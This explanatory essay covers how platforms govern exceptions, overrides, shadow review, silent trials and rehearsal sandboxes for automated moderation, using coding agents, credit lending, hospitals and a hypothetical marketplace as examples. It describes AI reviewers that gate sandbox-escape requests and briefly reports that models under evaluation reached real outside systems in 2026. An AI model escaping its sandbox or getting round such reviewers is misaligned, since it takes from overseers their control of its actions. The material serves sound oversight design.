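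Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives the example of a request to run "npm test", which runs a project's tests. In manual mode, the user can answer "Yes", which approves the command once, or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The second answer saves an allow rule in a settings file for future sessions anywhere in that repository, the folder of code under version control. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also covers versions of the command that the user has never seen.

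Approvals to edit files expire sooner. A user can let Claude Code keep editing files without asking, but the permission ends with the session.

Anthropic has put some limits on saved rules. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. If the user approves several commands joined together, it saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. This keeps each rule narrow, although one answer can now create five rules.

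The user can attach a comment to a single approval or denial, but not to an answer that saves a rule, so the decisions with the longest effect come with no explanation. A developer who opens the permissions list months later can see the rule and the file it came from, but has to guess why it was added. Before version 2.1.235 of Claude Code, a user could also widen an approval by accident, because pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

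In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, one kind of approval applies much more narrowly. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in which a second AI agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, the restricted environment where Codex works. If this reviewer denies a request, the user can pick the denied action from a list of up to ten and approve it. The approval covers only that exact action, for one retry in the same context. The reviewer then checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but it can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

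These two designs apply to different situations, since the Claude Code user is answering a routine question and the Codex user is overruling a refusal. Both tools allow single approvals and standing rules, but overruling a denial in Codex can't create a standing rule. A user who wants the action to go through every time has to change the configuration, which is a separate decision.

Single-use approvals become tiresome when the same harmless request keeps coming back. A developer whose agent runs the tests 40 times a day would face 200 prompts in a working week, and people who see that many prompts tend to stop reading them, so a saved rule for the test command is better. OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary when too many mundane actions need review. It recommends rules for precise commands such as "cargo test" and warns that a broad rule, such as one covering everything that starts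 with "python", often removes the protection altogether. Users can ask Codex to analyse records of past sessions before they change a rule.

The right scope for a standing rule depends on how often the action recurs and on the worst action the rule would allow. Tests run constantly, and a rule limited to them usually allows little harm. Deleting a database is hard to reverse, and it happens so rarely that requiring approval each time adds almost no work.

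### Overrides of credit scores

Lenders have more experience than most businesses with people overruling a model. A lender typically approves applicants who score above a cutoff and declines those below it, but loan officers can make exceptions for individual applicants.

FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, an undated blog series by a company that sells credit scores, distinguishes high-side overrides, where the lender declines an applicant who scored above the cutoff, from low-side overrides, where it approves one who scored below. FICO recommends setting the level of authority each override needs and recording a reason code, avoiding vague ones such as "miscellaneous".

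Suppose a lender makes 120 low-side overrides in a year, and 12 of the borrowers, or 10%, default. FICO's rule of thumb is that these loans should perform no worse than those just above the cutoff, where 5% of borrowers default in this example. Without reason codes, the lender would know only that its overrides are doing badly, and might ban them all. With codes, it finds this:

| Reason for approval | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
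|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant has verified savings | 80 | 3 | 3.8% |
| Applicant is a long-standing customer | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |

Loan officers have evidently trusted long-standing customers too much, so the lender should tighten its override policy for those customers. The approvals based on savings performed well, which suggests savings contain information the score lacks. With only 80 loans, the evidence is limited, but it would justify testing savings as an input to the next model.

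High-side overrides are harder to judge because the lender never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. When a lender has many of these overrides, FICO suggests approving a small portion of the applicants and tracking the results. It also advises lenders to check that high-side overrides don't disadvantage particular groups.

When one loan officer frequently overrides the score, the lender should find out why before changing anything. The officer may misunderstand the score, have information that the model lacks, or have noticed that the model is getting worse, and these explanations call for different responses. FICO adds that an override rate that rises over time can indicate falling confidence in the model and may justify rebuilding it.

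FICO also tells lenders that regulators will require them to document and monitor overrides, but the main US guidance has since changed. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists two other texts that the agencies rescinded: the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and its handbook booklet on model risk. The OCC announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

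The new guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, considering changes when the two keep diverging, and keeping documentation that helps staff track exceptions. It doesn't mention overrides by name, but a bank could reasonably apply all of this to them. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, though the agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models unsafely. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope. A bank now has to rely largely on its own judgement for the details of an override policy.

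### The parts of an exception

These companies' practices suggest that when a reviewer makes an exception to a rule, a marketplace should record the case it applies to, its scope, the specific reason for it, the level of authority required, and when it expires. In Codex, for example, an override applies to one exact action. The scope should be explicit because the difference between "npm test" and "npm test *" is easy to miss and matters later. Credit lenders have shown the value of requiring a specific reason and a set level of authority. In Claude Code, an exception can expire at the end of a session.

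For the letter opener, the exception might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | The listing "Brass dagger letter opener, 22 cm" from this seller |
| Scope | Lifts the weapons hold only, while the title and photographs stay the same |
| Reason | Code: "blade confirmed blunt by seller" |
| Authority | Reviewer, within her limit of one listing |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the seller edits the listing |

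When the seller renews the listing, the software checks for an exception before it applies the thresholds. If the exception has not expired and the title and photographs match those approved, the software publishes the listing without another review. Otherwise, it applies the thresholds as usual. Without the matching requirement, the seller could get a blunt letter opener approved and then replace the photographs with those of a sharp dagger.

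The reason code could also be misleading. The reviewer relied on the seller's word and a close-up, so "blade confirmed blunt" without "by seller" would overstate her evidence.

Some rules should allow no exceptions at this level. In Claude Code, a deny rule always takes priority over an allow rule, even when the allow rule is narrower. A user who has denied every command for Amazon's cloud service can't allow a harmless one that lists files without rewriting the broad rule. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a quick approval from weakening a prohibition. The marketplace might treat firearms this way and let reviewers make exceptions only for household blades.

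Exceptions that cover many cases need approval from more people. Meta uses "technical corrections" to automatically prevent enforcement of its rules against certain accounts. In its work on accounts that receive special treatment, the Oversight Board recommended that at least two teams with separate reporting lines take part in granting these corrections, and that Meta never use them for severe violations. Meta lists that recommendation as fully implemented but is still working on periodic audits of the accounts. The Board also asked Meta to announce how long its large-scale allowances would last and when they would expire, and Meta partly implemented this.

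### From repeated exceptions to a new rule

When reviewers keep making exceptions for the same reason, the rule itself may need to change. The marketplace could have its software open a proposal when reviewers make ten exceptions with the same reason code within 90 days. The software would attach the cases and send the proposal to the policy owner. The live rule would stay the same while she considers the proposal.

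The exceptions alone would mislead her. In the earlier example, the model sent 20 letter openers to review, and 8 of them were weapons. If reviewers judged them all correctly, they made 12 exceptions. A rule based only on those 12 would publish every letter opener automatically, including the 8 weapons, so the proposal also has to include the cases where reviewers refused an exception.

It should also name the reviewers. If one reviewer made 11 of the 12 exceptions, she may be more lenient than her colleagues, and the policy owner should compare their decisions on similar items before changing the rule.

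Suppose the exceptions prove sound. The policy owner now knows that reviewers keep writing to sellers to ask whether the blade is blunt. A better rule would require a photograph of the edge with every letter opener listing. This would give reviewers the evidence at the start and still keep sharp daggers off the site. Staff would test the rule before promotion, the approved step that brings it into live use, and could then close the exceptions it made unnecessary.

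If she rejects the proposal, she should record why. Otherwise, when the next ten exceptions come in, people will repeat the discussion without being able to tell whether the evidence has changed.

A count works as a trigger only for common cases. If reviewers see three antique bayonets a year and make an exception for each, they will never reach ten exceptions, even though the rule has failed every time. A second trigger based on the rate, such as exceptions in more than half of a category's cases over a year, would bring these cases to the policy owner's attention too.

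### Emergency rules

People may object that this process is slow. Suppose sellers start listing knives disguised as hairbrushes on a Friday evening, adding 40 listings an hour. When the policy owner returns 60 hours later, the marketplace has published 2,400 of them. The reviewer who noticed the first one could have blocked the rest if her decision had immediately become a rule.

The marketplace can get most of that speed by letting a duty manager issue a temporary rule. If she acts within an hour, about 40 knives get through. The rule should be as narrow as possible, and should hold matching listings for review so that staff can release the harmless ones. It should lapse after, say, 72 hours unless the policy owner confirms it.

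The time limit matters because rules written in a hurry are often too broad. If this one also catches five listings for ordinary hairbrushes an hour, it will affect 360 of them in 72 hours, or nearly 44,000 in a year if nobody looks at the rule again.

There are precedents for acting before the usual checks are complete. The Federal Reserve guidance allows for cases where an urgent business need requires a bank to use a model before validating it. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. But the guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation, so a temporary arrangement could last indefinitely. Meta describes some of its crisis responses as "time limited", and the Oversight Board has recommended that in-house staff give other reviewers "time-bound" guidance during a crisis.

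Before the policy owner confirms a temporary rule, she should see a sample of the listings it caught and the number that reviewers released. If she can renew every rule with one click, she will probably do so out of habit. Someone other than the duty manager should make the decision, since people are slow to find fault with their own emergency measures.

Letting a rule lapse also has a risk. If the policy owner is ill on Monday, a rule that has worked perfectly will switch off and sellers will be able to list the knives again. For the most serious harms, such as images of child abuse, the safer default is to keep the rule running and send the overdue review to someone more senior. The marketplace should choose the default for each category before an emergency, because nobody will have time to debate it during one.

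Giving every rule an expiry date would create too much work for reviewers. Checking each entry in a bank of one million images once a year would take about 2,700 re-reviews a day. For permanent rules that have already passed a full review, staff can instead use circuit breakers and random checks, which focus the work on the rules most likely to be wrong or to affect many people.

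## Shadow review of live cases

Shadow review is a second judgement on a live case that staff record and compare with the first, but that has no effect on the case. In one form, a policy owner runs a new rule or model in the background on current listings, where it can't block any of them, to see what it would do before promoting it. In the other, a second person judges the case without seeing what the first reviewer or the system decided.

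Running a candidate shows which outcomes it would change, and blind second review shows how far staff can trust the existing outcomes. The marketplace needs both because either the candidate or the production record could be wrong when they disagree.

Engineers usually call the first form shadow deployment. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) says it is usually the first step in bringing a model into live use. Hospitals run "silent trials". *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists three other names for these trials, including "shadow evaluation".

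Live cases expose faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for embodied agents, such as robots, first in a sandbox and then in shadow mode. On average, the shadow stage caught 17 more cases of behaviour drifting from policy and 8 cases of unstable retrying in each run. The sandbox found none of the retry faults, which appeared only under live timing.

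### Sampling, blinding and logging

Suppose the candidate rule blocks any listing that mentions a blade but has no close-up of the edge. As in the random audits described earlier, the marketplace picks 1,000 listings at random from everything sellers submit, including listings the current model would publish without review.

But a random sample contains few violations. If 5% of listings are weapons, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50. The sample is large enough to estimate how often the rule blocks listings, but it gives a less precise estimate of the share of weapons the rule catches. If the rule caught 70% of those 50 weapons, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

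The blind reviewer should see the evidence that the first reviewer had, without the score or the decision. In the letter opener case, the first reviewer relied on a private message from the seller. A second reviewer who can't see the message might disagree only because she has less evidence, but if she sees it, she can guess that her colleague had doubts. The marketplace should probably show her the message and the close-up but hide the first reviewer's note, since "blunt edge, seller confirmed" reveals the decision.

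Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested review without blinding in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*. Seventeen research staff graded the side effects of cancer immunotherapy described in 20 clinical notes, half of them with AI suggestions on screen. The suggestions raised agreement between staff from 0.22 to 0.85 in one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 in the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The share of correct grades for current side effects rose only from 76.3% to 80.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gallifant and colleagues think staff probably anchored on the suggestions. If two reviewers have both seen the model's answer, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

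For each case, the software should log both judgements, the reasons, the time, the versions of the rule and the policy, and a copy of the listing as it was at that time. Without that copy, nobody can tell later whether the reviewers disagreed or the seller changed the photographs.

A laboratory that produces intense X-rays for experiments used this kind of log to test *GoniOwl*, a model that checks the area around a sample to prevent collisions. The model ran in the background from July 2025 to February 2026. Whenever the model disagreed with the operator or an older detection method, a script copied the image into a review folder, labelled with the event number, the time and the original probabilities. Staff can run each later version of the model on the same images.

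The laboratory also compared the operators' and the model's answers with independently verified labels. The operators were right 96% of the time. The model was right 99% of the time and marked the remaining 1% "undetermined". If the laboratory had used the operators' answers as ground truth, it would have counted the model as wrong each time the model correctly disagreed with an operator.

### Keeping shadow results out of live cases and training data

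A shadow result is harmless only if the software can't act on it. The live system copies each sampled listing to a separate queue, which the shadow software reads under its own account. This account can write to a shadow log but has no permission to change a listing, message a seller or edit the review queue. The live system doesn't wait for the shadow result, so a slow or broken shadow system can't delay a sale.

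The job that builds training sets runs under a separate account that can't read the shadow log. Every entry in the log also has its training permission set to "refused". That setting matters because an analyst may copy the log into a table that the job can read.

AI agents need an extra safeguard because they act through tools. A shadow copy of the marketplace's seller assistant could send a seller a second, contradictory reply. Engineers therefore replace each tool that changes anything with a stand-in that records the request without carrying it out.

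Hospitals differ in where they keep shadow predictions. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London stored its predictions for 1,052 admissions out of clinicians' view. Amsterdam UMC runs the model in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* on a separate computing cluster but puts the results into its patient records system for researchers to use. Access settings probably hide the results from doctors there, so one wrong setting could show a doctor a score. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends keeping shadow outputs out of the medical record.

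A score can lead to an action in very few steps. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis warning system in which software writes a risk score to the patient's record, and the new entry triggers an alert to a nurse. To run such a system silently, engineers have to stop it from writing the score or triggering the alert.

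They should also test the barriers. For example, they can post a fake listing, give it a shadow result of "block", and check that it stays on the site and never appears in a training set.

A blind reviewer who finds a serious problem, such as a sharp dagger already on sale, needs a way to act on it. She can file an ordinary report, which opens a new case for someone else to decide. Her shadow judgement still changes nothing, and the log should note that she filed the report.

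### Comparing 1,000 listings

After a week, the team has two judgements on each of the 1,000 listings:

| | Reviewers allow | Reviewers block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule allows | 905 | 15 | 920 |
| Rule blocks | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The rule and the reviewers agree on 905 + 35 = 940 listings, or 94%. This doesn't show that the rule works, because a rule that allowed everything would agree with the reviewers on 950 listings, or 95%, and would never block a weapon.

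Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The rule allows 92% of listings and the reviewers allow 95%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would allow 0.92 × 0.95 = 87.4% of listings and both would block 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%, so they would agree on 87.8%. Then:

kappa = (0.940 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.51

The rule achieves about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The rule that allows everything gets a kappa of 0. Kappa also depends on how common blocks are. If the rule and the reviewers each blocked half of all listings, 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88, so the team shouldn't compare kappas from queues with very different shares of weapon listings.

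McNemar's test looks only at the 60 disagreements and asks whether they lean one way. If the rule and the reviewers were equally strict, the disagreements should split about 30 to 30. They split 45 to 15:

McNemar's statistic = (45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

Values above 3.84 would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and a value of 15 or more about once in 10,000, so the team can be confident that the rule is stricter than its reviewers. The rule blocks 8% of listings and the reviewers block 5%, a difference of 3 percentage points, give or take about 1.5.

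Kappa and McNemar's statistic can change independently. If the disagreements had split 30 to 30, kappa would still be about 0.51, but McNemar's statistic would be 0. The rule would block as many listings as the reviewers, but often different ones. Neither statistic measures whether the rule or the reviewers are right.

### Settling disagreements and deciding when to stop

To find that out, a third person examines the 60 disputed listings without knowing which judgement came from the rule. Suppose she finds that 12 of the 45 listings that only the rule blocked are weapons, as are 10 of the 15 that only the reviewers blocked. If the agreed judgements are all correct, the sample contains 35 + 12 + 10 = 57 weapons:

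| | Weapons caught | Weapons missed | Harmless listings blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate rule | 47 | 10 | 33 |
| Blind reviewers | 45 | 12 | 5 |

The rule catches two more weapons than the reviewers and blocks 28 more harmless listings. The policy owner shouldn't let it block anything automatically, but she might use it to hold listings for review.

Cases where the rule and the reviewers agree need checking too, since both can make the same mistake. If 25 of the 905 listings that both allowed were weapons, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

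Checking only one kind of disagreement makes a system look better than it is. Shashikumar and colleagues had two clinicians review 50 patients for whom the sepsis system had raised a false alarm. The clinicians agreed that 31 of them had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, which suggests that many of the alarms were useful. But the clinicians were co-authors and knew that an alarm had sounded. Reviewing only false alarms also can't identify patients the system missed.

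Before the first case, the team should decide how many listings it will compare and what result would justify promotion. If the team tests for a difference after every 100 listings and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm over ten tests is about 19% rather than 5%. The team also needs a rule for stopping early if, for instance, the shadow software starts to slow the live site.

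*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a comparison in which ten clinicians each reviewed 80 past cases without knowing whether the suggested diagnoses and orders came from one of two models or from the original clinicians. The researchers decided in advance to treat the sources as equivalent if they differed by no more than one disagreement per case.

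### Meta's reviews of business agents

Meta has published one of the fullest accounts of blind review in a live AI product. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes AI agents that answer customers' questions using a business's catalogue and procedures. Other language models judge whether each conversation succeeded and, if it failed, whether the agent made a mistake or the business had never supplied the information the agent needed.

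A human reviewer labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. If the reviewer and the judge agree, their answer becomes the final label. If they disagree, the case goes to a second reviewer, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators then audit a sample of the second reviewers' decisions, and a smaller group of experts can override the auditors.

Luo and Gao compared how well this combined process, the judge alone and the human alone determined whether the agent had completed the customer's task. Precision is the share of conversations labelled complete in which the task was completed, and recall is the share of conversations with a completed task that were labelled complete.

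| Agent and measure | Judge alone | Human alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, accuracy | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent A, precision | 66.7% | 51.3% | 71.4% |
| Agent A, recall | 53.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Agent B, accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Agent B, precision | 55.8% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| Agent B, recall | 68.6% | 51.4% | 71.4% |

The combined process did best on every measure, but Luo and Gao had no confidence intervals or paired tests such as McNemar's, so they don't claim it is statistically better. The process also adds a second, stronger reviewer to the difficult cases, so some of the gain may come from that person rather than from pairing a human with a model.

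Their main measure of quality is the net detection rate, which is the share of real problems that a labeller catches minus the share of good cases it wrongly flags. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the labels contain no information. The rate is also the fraction of a real change that the labels will pick up. If the judge scores 0.55 and the agent's true failure rate falls by 10 points, the measured failure rate will fall by about 5.5 points, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

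When auditors first checked a panel of judges that had been in use for more than a year, it scored −0.022 at detecting the agent's own failures, slightly worse than guessing. Tests of the individual parts had looked acceptable, and the humans in the process had been compensating for the judges' errors. After repeated audits and revisions, the score rose to 0.550, against 0.611 for the human comparison. The score for detecting information missing from the business's data rose from 0.299 to 0.686, above the human comparison of 0.553. The guidelines, the judges and the reviewers' training all changed over this period, so the results don't show which change helped.

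The net detection rate can hide many false positives when violations are rare. In the marketplace example, the rate is 0.79 for the candidate rule and 0.78 for the reviewers, even though the rule blocks 33 harmless listings and the reviewers block 5.

Meta also reuses some of the results through a declared process. It adds settled disagreements to reference sets used to test reviewers and judges, and it tests each new version of a judge on a separate, fixed set that experts have checked.

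### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals have a strong reason to test AI silently, since a bad live trial could hurt patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) used a silent trial to choose settings for a system that moves suspicious X-rays up the reading queue. The system can detect 124 findings, and hospitals have to decide which of them should make an X-ray urgent.

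The system ran in shadow mode at seven hospital organisations in Greater Manchester in June and July 2024. It analysed 13,802 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested, and no clinician saw the results. The researchers also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. They then compared three settings:

| Findings that make an X-ray urgent | Known cancers flagged | New X-rays flagged |
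|---|---|---|
| 18, chosen by statistics | 90.80% | 1,490 (10.80%) |
| 32, chosen with clinicians | 95.87% | 2,987 (21.64%) |
| 41, the full high-priority list | 97.27% | 5,234 (37.92%) |

The researchers estimated that moving from 18 findings to 32 would catch 7 more cancers among the new X-rays and add 1,497 urgent readings, or about 214 per extra cancer. Moving from 32 to 41 would catch only 2 more and add 2,247 readings, or over 1,100 per extra cancer. The researchers favoured the middle setting, and they made these estimates before the system had affected any patients.

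Nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer, and the researchers assumed that 1% did. They also left out known cancers where the original radiologist had reported no abnormality, so the 95.87% figure is weak evidence about cancers that people overlook. The paper reports that 99.95% of unflagged patients would be free of cancer, but at the assumed 1% rate, a system that flagged nobody would score 99%. Two of the authors worked for the companies that supplied the AI and the platform it ran on.

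Silent trials can also reveal that a system performs worse on new cases. Gallifant and colleagues ran their system silently for three months in 2025 on 884 new clinical notes. For current side effects, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.92 on notes from earlier years to 0.72 in the silent trial. The system matched the human grades in only 62% of notes. The researchers attribute the decline to changes in record templates, writing habits and the mix of patients. Only the first 102 notes were labelled by two people, and the team didn't calculate in advance how many notes it needed.

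In *From prediction to practice*, a hospital silently tested a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Over 13 months and 5,882 appointments, its AUC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in earlier testing. The model's most informative input was whether staff had left the reason for the appointment blank, which they did less and less often.

Other systems do about as well on live cases as on past ones. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) had a model and the doctors who ordered a genetic test each estimate its result before the laboratory reported it, so neither could have seen the answer. The model's AUC was 0.77, about the same as on past cases, even though an update to the hospital's records system changed the names of some drugs during the study.

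The quality of silent trials varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against a clinical ground truth. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that no formal guidelines for these trials exist yet.

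### Consequences that a shadow run can't show

A shadow run can't show what effects the system's decisions would have had. If the candidate rule went live, some weapons sellers would notice and stop using the word "blade", but during the shadow run they don't know that the rule exists.

The problem is worse for agents that hold conversations. Suppose the live assistant asks a seller for a photograph, while the shadow version would have asked for the blade's length. The seller sends a photograph, and from then on the shadow version is responding to a conversation it would not have had, so only its first different reply is a fair comparison.

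Shadow review can't establish whether acting on a model's recommendations would help people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers listed the 100 people a model rated most likely to become homeless, without using the list to decide who got help. Over the next year, 22 of them used homelessness services. The existing process missed 17 people on the list who would have got help under the model. The trial couldn't establish whether rental assistance would have kept them housed, so the researchers then planned a randomised trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes passive shadow runs from active A/B tests.

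One advantage of shadow predictions is that nobody acts on them, so unlike the warnings in the earlier hospital examples, they can't prevent the outcomes that researchers use to check them.

Reviewers may also behave differently when they know their decisions won't count. They may hurry, or block doubtful listings freely because no seller will appeal. As with audited listings, the marketplace can mix shadow cases into the ordinary queue. It should tell reviewers that some of their cases are second reviews without saying which.

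Shadow review also creates another copy of live data, which needs its own access limits and deletion date. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a team that uses a model to judge coding sessions containing source code and the names of internal systems. The team kept those sessions inside the organisation rather than send them to an outside service. It also wanted to keep the judge on one version, since an outside supplier could change the model halfway through a comparison.

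The largest cost is usually staff time. That team estimated that a large language model would cost about $6.30 to judge 1,000 sessions. The ten clinicians in the primary-care study were paid $12.50 per review, or $1,000 each for 80 reviews. The tasks differ, but the price gap is large enough that teams will be tempted to replace the blind reviewers with another model. For the marketplace, 1,000 reviews at two minutes each and 60 disputed cases at ten minutes each would take about 43 hours.

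### When agreement becomes a target

A company that already compares reviewers' decisions can easily start using the comparisons to score the reviewers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings* (2025) draws on interviews with 13 current and former moderators in Turkey who reviewed TikTok videos for Telus Digital, an outsourcing company. Workers said that Telus assessed their accuracy by comparing their decisions with those of a separate team, and that they had to score at least 94%.

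Such a score measures agreement, and it equals accuracy only if the separate team is always right. Suppose that team is wrong about 7% of a moderator's cases. If she judged every video correctly, she would score 93% and miss the target. She could raise her score by predicting that team's decisions, even when she disagreed with them. The company would then lose the independent judgement that made the second review worth paying for.

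An inattentive reviewer can also meet a high agreement target. In the sample of 1,000 listings, a reviewer who allowed everything would match the blind reviewers 95% of the time and pass. TikTok's queues probably contain a higher share of violations, so a reviewer who allowed everything there might not pass.

A moderator can also miss the target by chance. One who agrees with the other team 96% of the time in the long run would still score below 94% in about one in nine samples of 100 decisions, which is a serious risk if her job depends on the score. One of the dismissed workers told TBIJ that his managers had described him as a low performer but had never warned him. Telus said the dismissals of the workers who are suing it followed misconduct, performance problems or workforce reductions. TBIJ's report doesn't establish that the target changed anyone's decisions about videos.

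Luo and Gao's results suggest why a company should worry when its reviewers and auditors stop disagreeing. Late in their study, the human reviewers' labels no longer differed from the auditors' on any measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy after that point as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

Companies still need to identify reviewers who make many mistakes. The marketplace could score reviewers only on cases that a third person has settled, and let them contest a result before it counts. When the third person sides with a reviewer against the reference team, the correction should raise the reviewer's score and lower the reference team's.

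## Rehearsal environments and approval of changes

Shadow review can go only as fast as live cases arrive. If the policy owner wants to try a rule on last year's listings in an afternoon, or on a disguised knife that nobody has listed yet, she needs a rehearsal environment, an isolated copy of the system where staff can try changes on past or invented cases without real consequences. Engineers often call this a sandbox, but the EU's AI Act uses "AI regulatory sandbox" differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a framework for developing and testing a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes in real-world conditions.

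### The parts of a rehearsal environment

Engineers start with a frozen copy of everything that helps decide a case, including the model's weights, thresholds, keyword rules, image banks and any exceptions still in force. They first run this copy, unchanged, on last week's listings, where it should give the same results as the live system. If it differs on 30 of 2,000 listings, they need to find out why before they test a rule that might change only 60. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they should run a system that uses one several times to measure how much its answers vary before they change anything.

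A rehearsal must show each past case with the data that was available when the case was first decided. If it uses a seller's current complaint count, the count will include complaints about the listing being tested, and any rule that relies on complaints will seem better than it is. The archived cases also contain personal data, so using them for rehearsal needs separate permission.

Staff can fill the gaps with invented cases, such as a listing for a knife hidden in a hairbrush or one that spells "dagger" with a digit in place of a letter. These cases show whether a rule can handle a trick but not how often sellers will try it.

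The copy also needs simulated outside services. In a shadow run, engineers can record the assistant's request and leave it unanswered, but in a rehearsal the assistant needs a reply before it can continue. A simulated seller might say that the blade is blunt, send the wrong photograph or never answer. Engineers should make the simulated services fail occasionally, since real ones do.

The rehearsal copy uses its own accounts, which the live systems reject, and writes to its own storage. Engineers often make the copy by duplicating the live system, including its passwords, so they have to replace every password before the first run. The software marks each result as a rehearsal and adds a run number. The mark belongs in the record itself because a folder name is lost when someone exports the table.

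### Leakage in both directions

Suppose the marketplace suspends any seller who has three blocked listings, and engineers rehearse a new rule five times. If the results reach the live database, a seller with one affected listing will have five blocks on her record and will be suspended because of a rule that never went live. The false decisions could also enter the next training set as if reviewers had made them.

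A rehearsal can also leak in the other direction, by acting on the real world. Archived cases contain real email addresses, so an assistant that can send mail during a rehearsal could tell hundreds of sellers that their old listings are gone. If it can reach the payment service, it could also issue real refunds. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real outside systems.

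One barrier between the rehearsal copy and the live system isn't enough, because labels get lost and people copy passwords by mistake. The live database should reject any record that is marked as a rehearsal or comes from a rehearsal account. The network should block the rehearsal copy from reaching any outside address, and engineers should replace the sellers' email addresses in it with ones the marketplace controls.

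### Replaying 2,000 listings

Suppose the policy owner proposes to block every listing that contains the phrase "battle ready". Engineers replay the 2,000 listings from one week that mentioned a blade or a sword. The rule would block 60 listings that the marketplace had published.

Reviewers then relabel those 60 listings blind, mixed with some unchanged ones. They find 42 weapons, which the rule corrects, and 18 harmless listings, which the rule gets newly wrong, for a net gain of 24. McNemar's statistic is (42 − 18)² / 60 = 9.6. A value this large would arise by chance only about once in 500, so the rule appears to correct more listings than it gets newly wrong.

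But 15 of the 18 errors fall on sellers who make foam swords for costumes and role-playing games:

| Sellers | Listings replayed | Weapons newly blocked | Harmless listings newly blocked | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prop makers | 100 | 1 | 15 | −14 |
| Everyone else | 1,900 | 41 | 3 | +38 |
| Total | 2,000 | 42 | 18 | +24 |

The rule would block 15% of the prop makers' listings. If that week was typical, they would lose about 780 harmless listings a year. The 15 to 1 split is also unlikely to be chance. If corrections and errors were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,000 times.

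The net gain also counts a weapon on sale and a blocked foam sword as equally bad. If the policy owner thinks a missed weapon is five times worse, the total becomes 5 × 42 − 18 = 192, which makes the rule look much better. For the prop makers it becomes 5 × 1 − 15 = −10. Whatever the weights, this small group has 15 of the 18 wrongly blocked listings, and the policy owner has to decide whether that is acceptable. She may be able to avoid this by exempting listings that give the material as foam, or by holding "battle ready" listings for review instead of blocking them.

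If she amends the rule, engineers should replay the amended version on different listings. She wrote the foam exemption after seeing those 15 errors, so it is bound to do well on them. Sellers of real swords may also learn to write "foam".

Reviewers can compare the old rule with the new one by relabeling only the listings whose outcome changes. Both rules treat the other 1,940 identically, so any errors there don't affect the comparison. The replay therefore measures the difference between the rules, but not how many weapons both miss.

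### Why archived decisions can't be the answer key

Scoring the new rule against the archived decisions would save engineers the time of relabelling the 60 listings, but it would count all 60 as errors because the marketplace published them. The 42 weapons the rule caught would count against it just as much as the foam swords. The rule would score 97%, while a proposal to change nothing would score 100%.

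The archive also has the faults that make review decisions poor training labels, such as listings that nobody reviewed and reviewers who had seen the model's score.

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted *Annex 22*, a guideline on AI in medicine manufacturing. The draft calls for a process that gives test labels "a very high degree of correctness", such as independent checks by several experts. Under the draft, a model should also do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to measure the old process too. Archived records can't provide that measurement, because the old process would match its own records perfectly and no replacement could score higher.

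### From proposal to live use

To promote a major change, the marketplace could take this route:

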